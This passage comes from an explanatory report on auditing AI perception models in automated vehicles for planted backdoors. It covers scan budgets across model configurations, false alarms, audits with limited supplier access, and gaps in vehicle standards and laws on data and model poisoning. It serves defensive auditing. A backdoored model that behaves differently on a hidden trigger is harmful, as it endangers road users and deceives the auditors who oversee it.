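The average is only 13 per 10,000, which hides the high rate in the large configuration. But the large configuration runs in storms, when visibility is poor, so either the weather or a backdoor could explain the high rate. To test this, the auditor can run the 116 storm recordings through the small and medium configurations. If they miss the same objects, bad weather is the more likely cause.

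Calculating such rates also requires knowing how much each configuration was used. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, similarly considers crash counts uninformative without the number of miles driven. It also wants companies to report other details of each incident, such as system failures and remote assistance, but does not mention the model's configuration.

### A sample budget

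Suppose a scan takes one GPU hour, finds the backdoor in the target configuration 90% of the time, and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean configurations. These figures and the 12-configuration list are invented. The last column assumes that the auditor instead scans 66 configurations at random, the average number that Oygenblik and colleagues say a tester would need.

| Configurations on the list | Full scan (GPU hours) | Expected false alarms in a clean model | Chance that 66 random scans include the target |
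|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0.24 | 100% (only 12 scans needed) |
| 243 | 243 | 4.9 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 6.6% |
| 59,049 | 59,049 | 1,181 | 0.1% |

For 12 configurations, a full scan takes fewer scans than 66 random draws and is more thorough. For 1,000, the better choice depends on how many configurations the backdoor has spread to. If a scanner would react to 33 of them, about 86 random scans would give a 95% chance of including at least one. If it would react only to the target, the auditor would need 950 scans for the same chance, and might as well scan the whole list. Since the auditor doesn't know how many would trigger the scanner, it makes sense to scan the list in random order, investigate alarms as they occur, and continue to the end if none proves real.

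False alarms also make audits take longer. If an analyst spends eight hours investigating each false alarm, a clean model with 12 configurations would require about two hours of investigation on average, and one with 1,000 would require 160. If one in 100 models has a backdoor and each model has 12 configurations, auditing 100 models would produce an average of about 24 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones.

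The false alarms will probably come in groups, because configurations that share weights are likely to share natural trojans. An auditor may get no alarms from one clean model and twelve from another, but if all twelve are for the same pattern, the auditor needs to investigate only once.

### Auditing with limited access

How much of the audit is possible depends on what the supplier provides:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | What the auditor cannot do |
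|---|---|---|
| Weights, scheduler code and clean pictures | List, scan and compare all configurations | Search the training data for poisoned examples |
| Weights, but no pictures | Inspect the weights and use the few scanners that need no pictures | Compare configurations on real road signs |
| Clean pictures and a way to run any chosen configuration | Compare configurations and use a black-box scanner such as DeBackdoor | Inspect weights or activations |
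| A black box that chooses its own configuration | Test whichever configuration is running | Be sure of having tested them all |

The last case is the hardest. The auditor can simulate different speeds, weather and computing loads to make the scheduler switch, and may get some idea of which configuration is active from differences in running time. But the configuration has to stay the same throughout a long black-box search such as DeBackdoor's, so a buyer should ask for a test mode that can hold any approved configuration fixed. The supplier would not have to disclose the weights, but the buyer would still have to trust that the test mode runs the same model as the car.

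### What do standards and laws require?

As of December 2026, none of the main vehicle standards and laws appears to require a backdoor test or a separate test of each configuration. Several contain broader requirements that could cover a poisoned or altered model:

| Rule | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (in force since 2021) | A certified system for managing cybersecurity risks, including risks from suppliers, with security testing and monitoring for attacks |
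| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Analysis and treatment of cybersecurity threats throughout the vehicle's life, without prescribing particular technical solutions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | A reasoned case that AI components are safe, covering their data, training and errors |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (adopted in 2024) | Where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect data poisoning and model poisoning in high-risk AI systems |

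Under UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434, a manufacturer that identifies a poisoned model as a threat must address the risk, but largely decides how to test for poisoning. ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on errors and faults that make AI components unsafe, not on deliberate attacks.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the subject because it mentions both kinds of poisoning. However, the Act as adopted does not apply that article directly to vehicles covered by EU type approval, which authorities grant before a vehicle can be sold. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes more detailed rules under vehicle law.

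If one country's authority began requiring a backdoor test under UN Regulation 155, other authorities would probably hear about it. Guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tells authorities to share cybersecurity information with each other at least 14 days before a first approval, and to repeat the procedure whenever they change their assessment methods.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the newest rules, a global technical regulation specifically for automated driving and a parallel regulation for countries that use type approval. According to UN News, manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their test environments are credible and monitor vehicles after deployment. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, adds that the rules treat cybersecurity as a responsibility throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with UN Regulation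 155 and with UN Regulation 156 on software updates.

Neither of these summaries mentions poisoned models or tests of separate configurations, and neither does the list of the draft's contents in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. This fits the general approach of the rules. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they rely more on safety management, monitoring and the manufacturer's safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. A manufacturer could include the list of approved configurations and the scan results in its safety case, but the published summaries do not suggest that this is required.

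The rules have not yet taken full effect either. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the type-approval version, draft Regulation 185, on 30 July 2026. It will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot come into force before late January 2027. Countries that use the global technical regulation must first write it into their own law. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

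Authorities could still use the guidance that will accompany the UN rules to ask manufacturers for test results from every configuration that the scheduler can select. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft of that guidance, which is meant to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide and is due for further work in September 2026.

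In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly steps in after the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports wants independent experts or the regulator to assess manufacturers' safety cases. Independent assessment also helps with backdoors, because an insider who planted one could influence the manufacturer's own audit.
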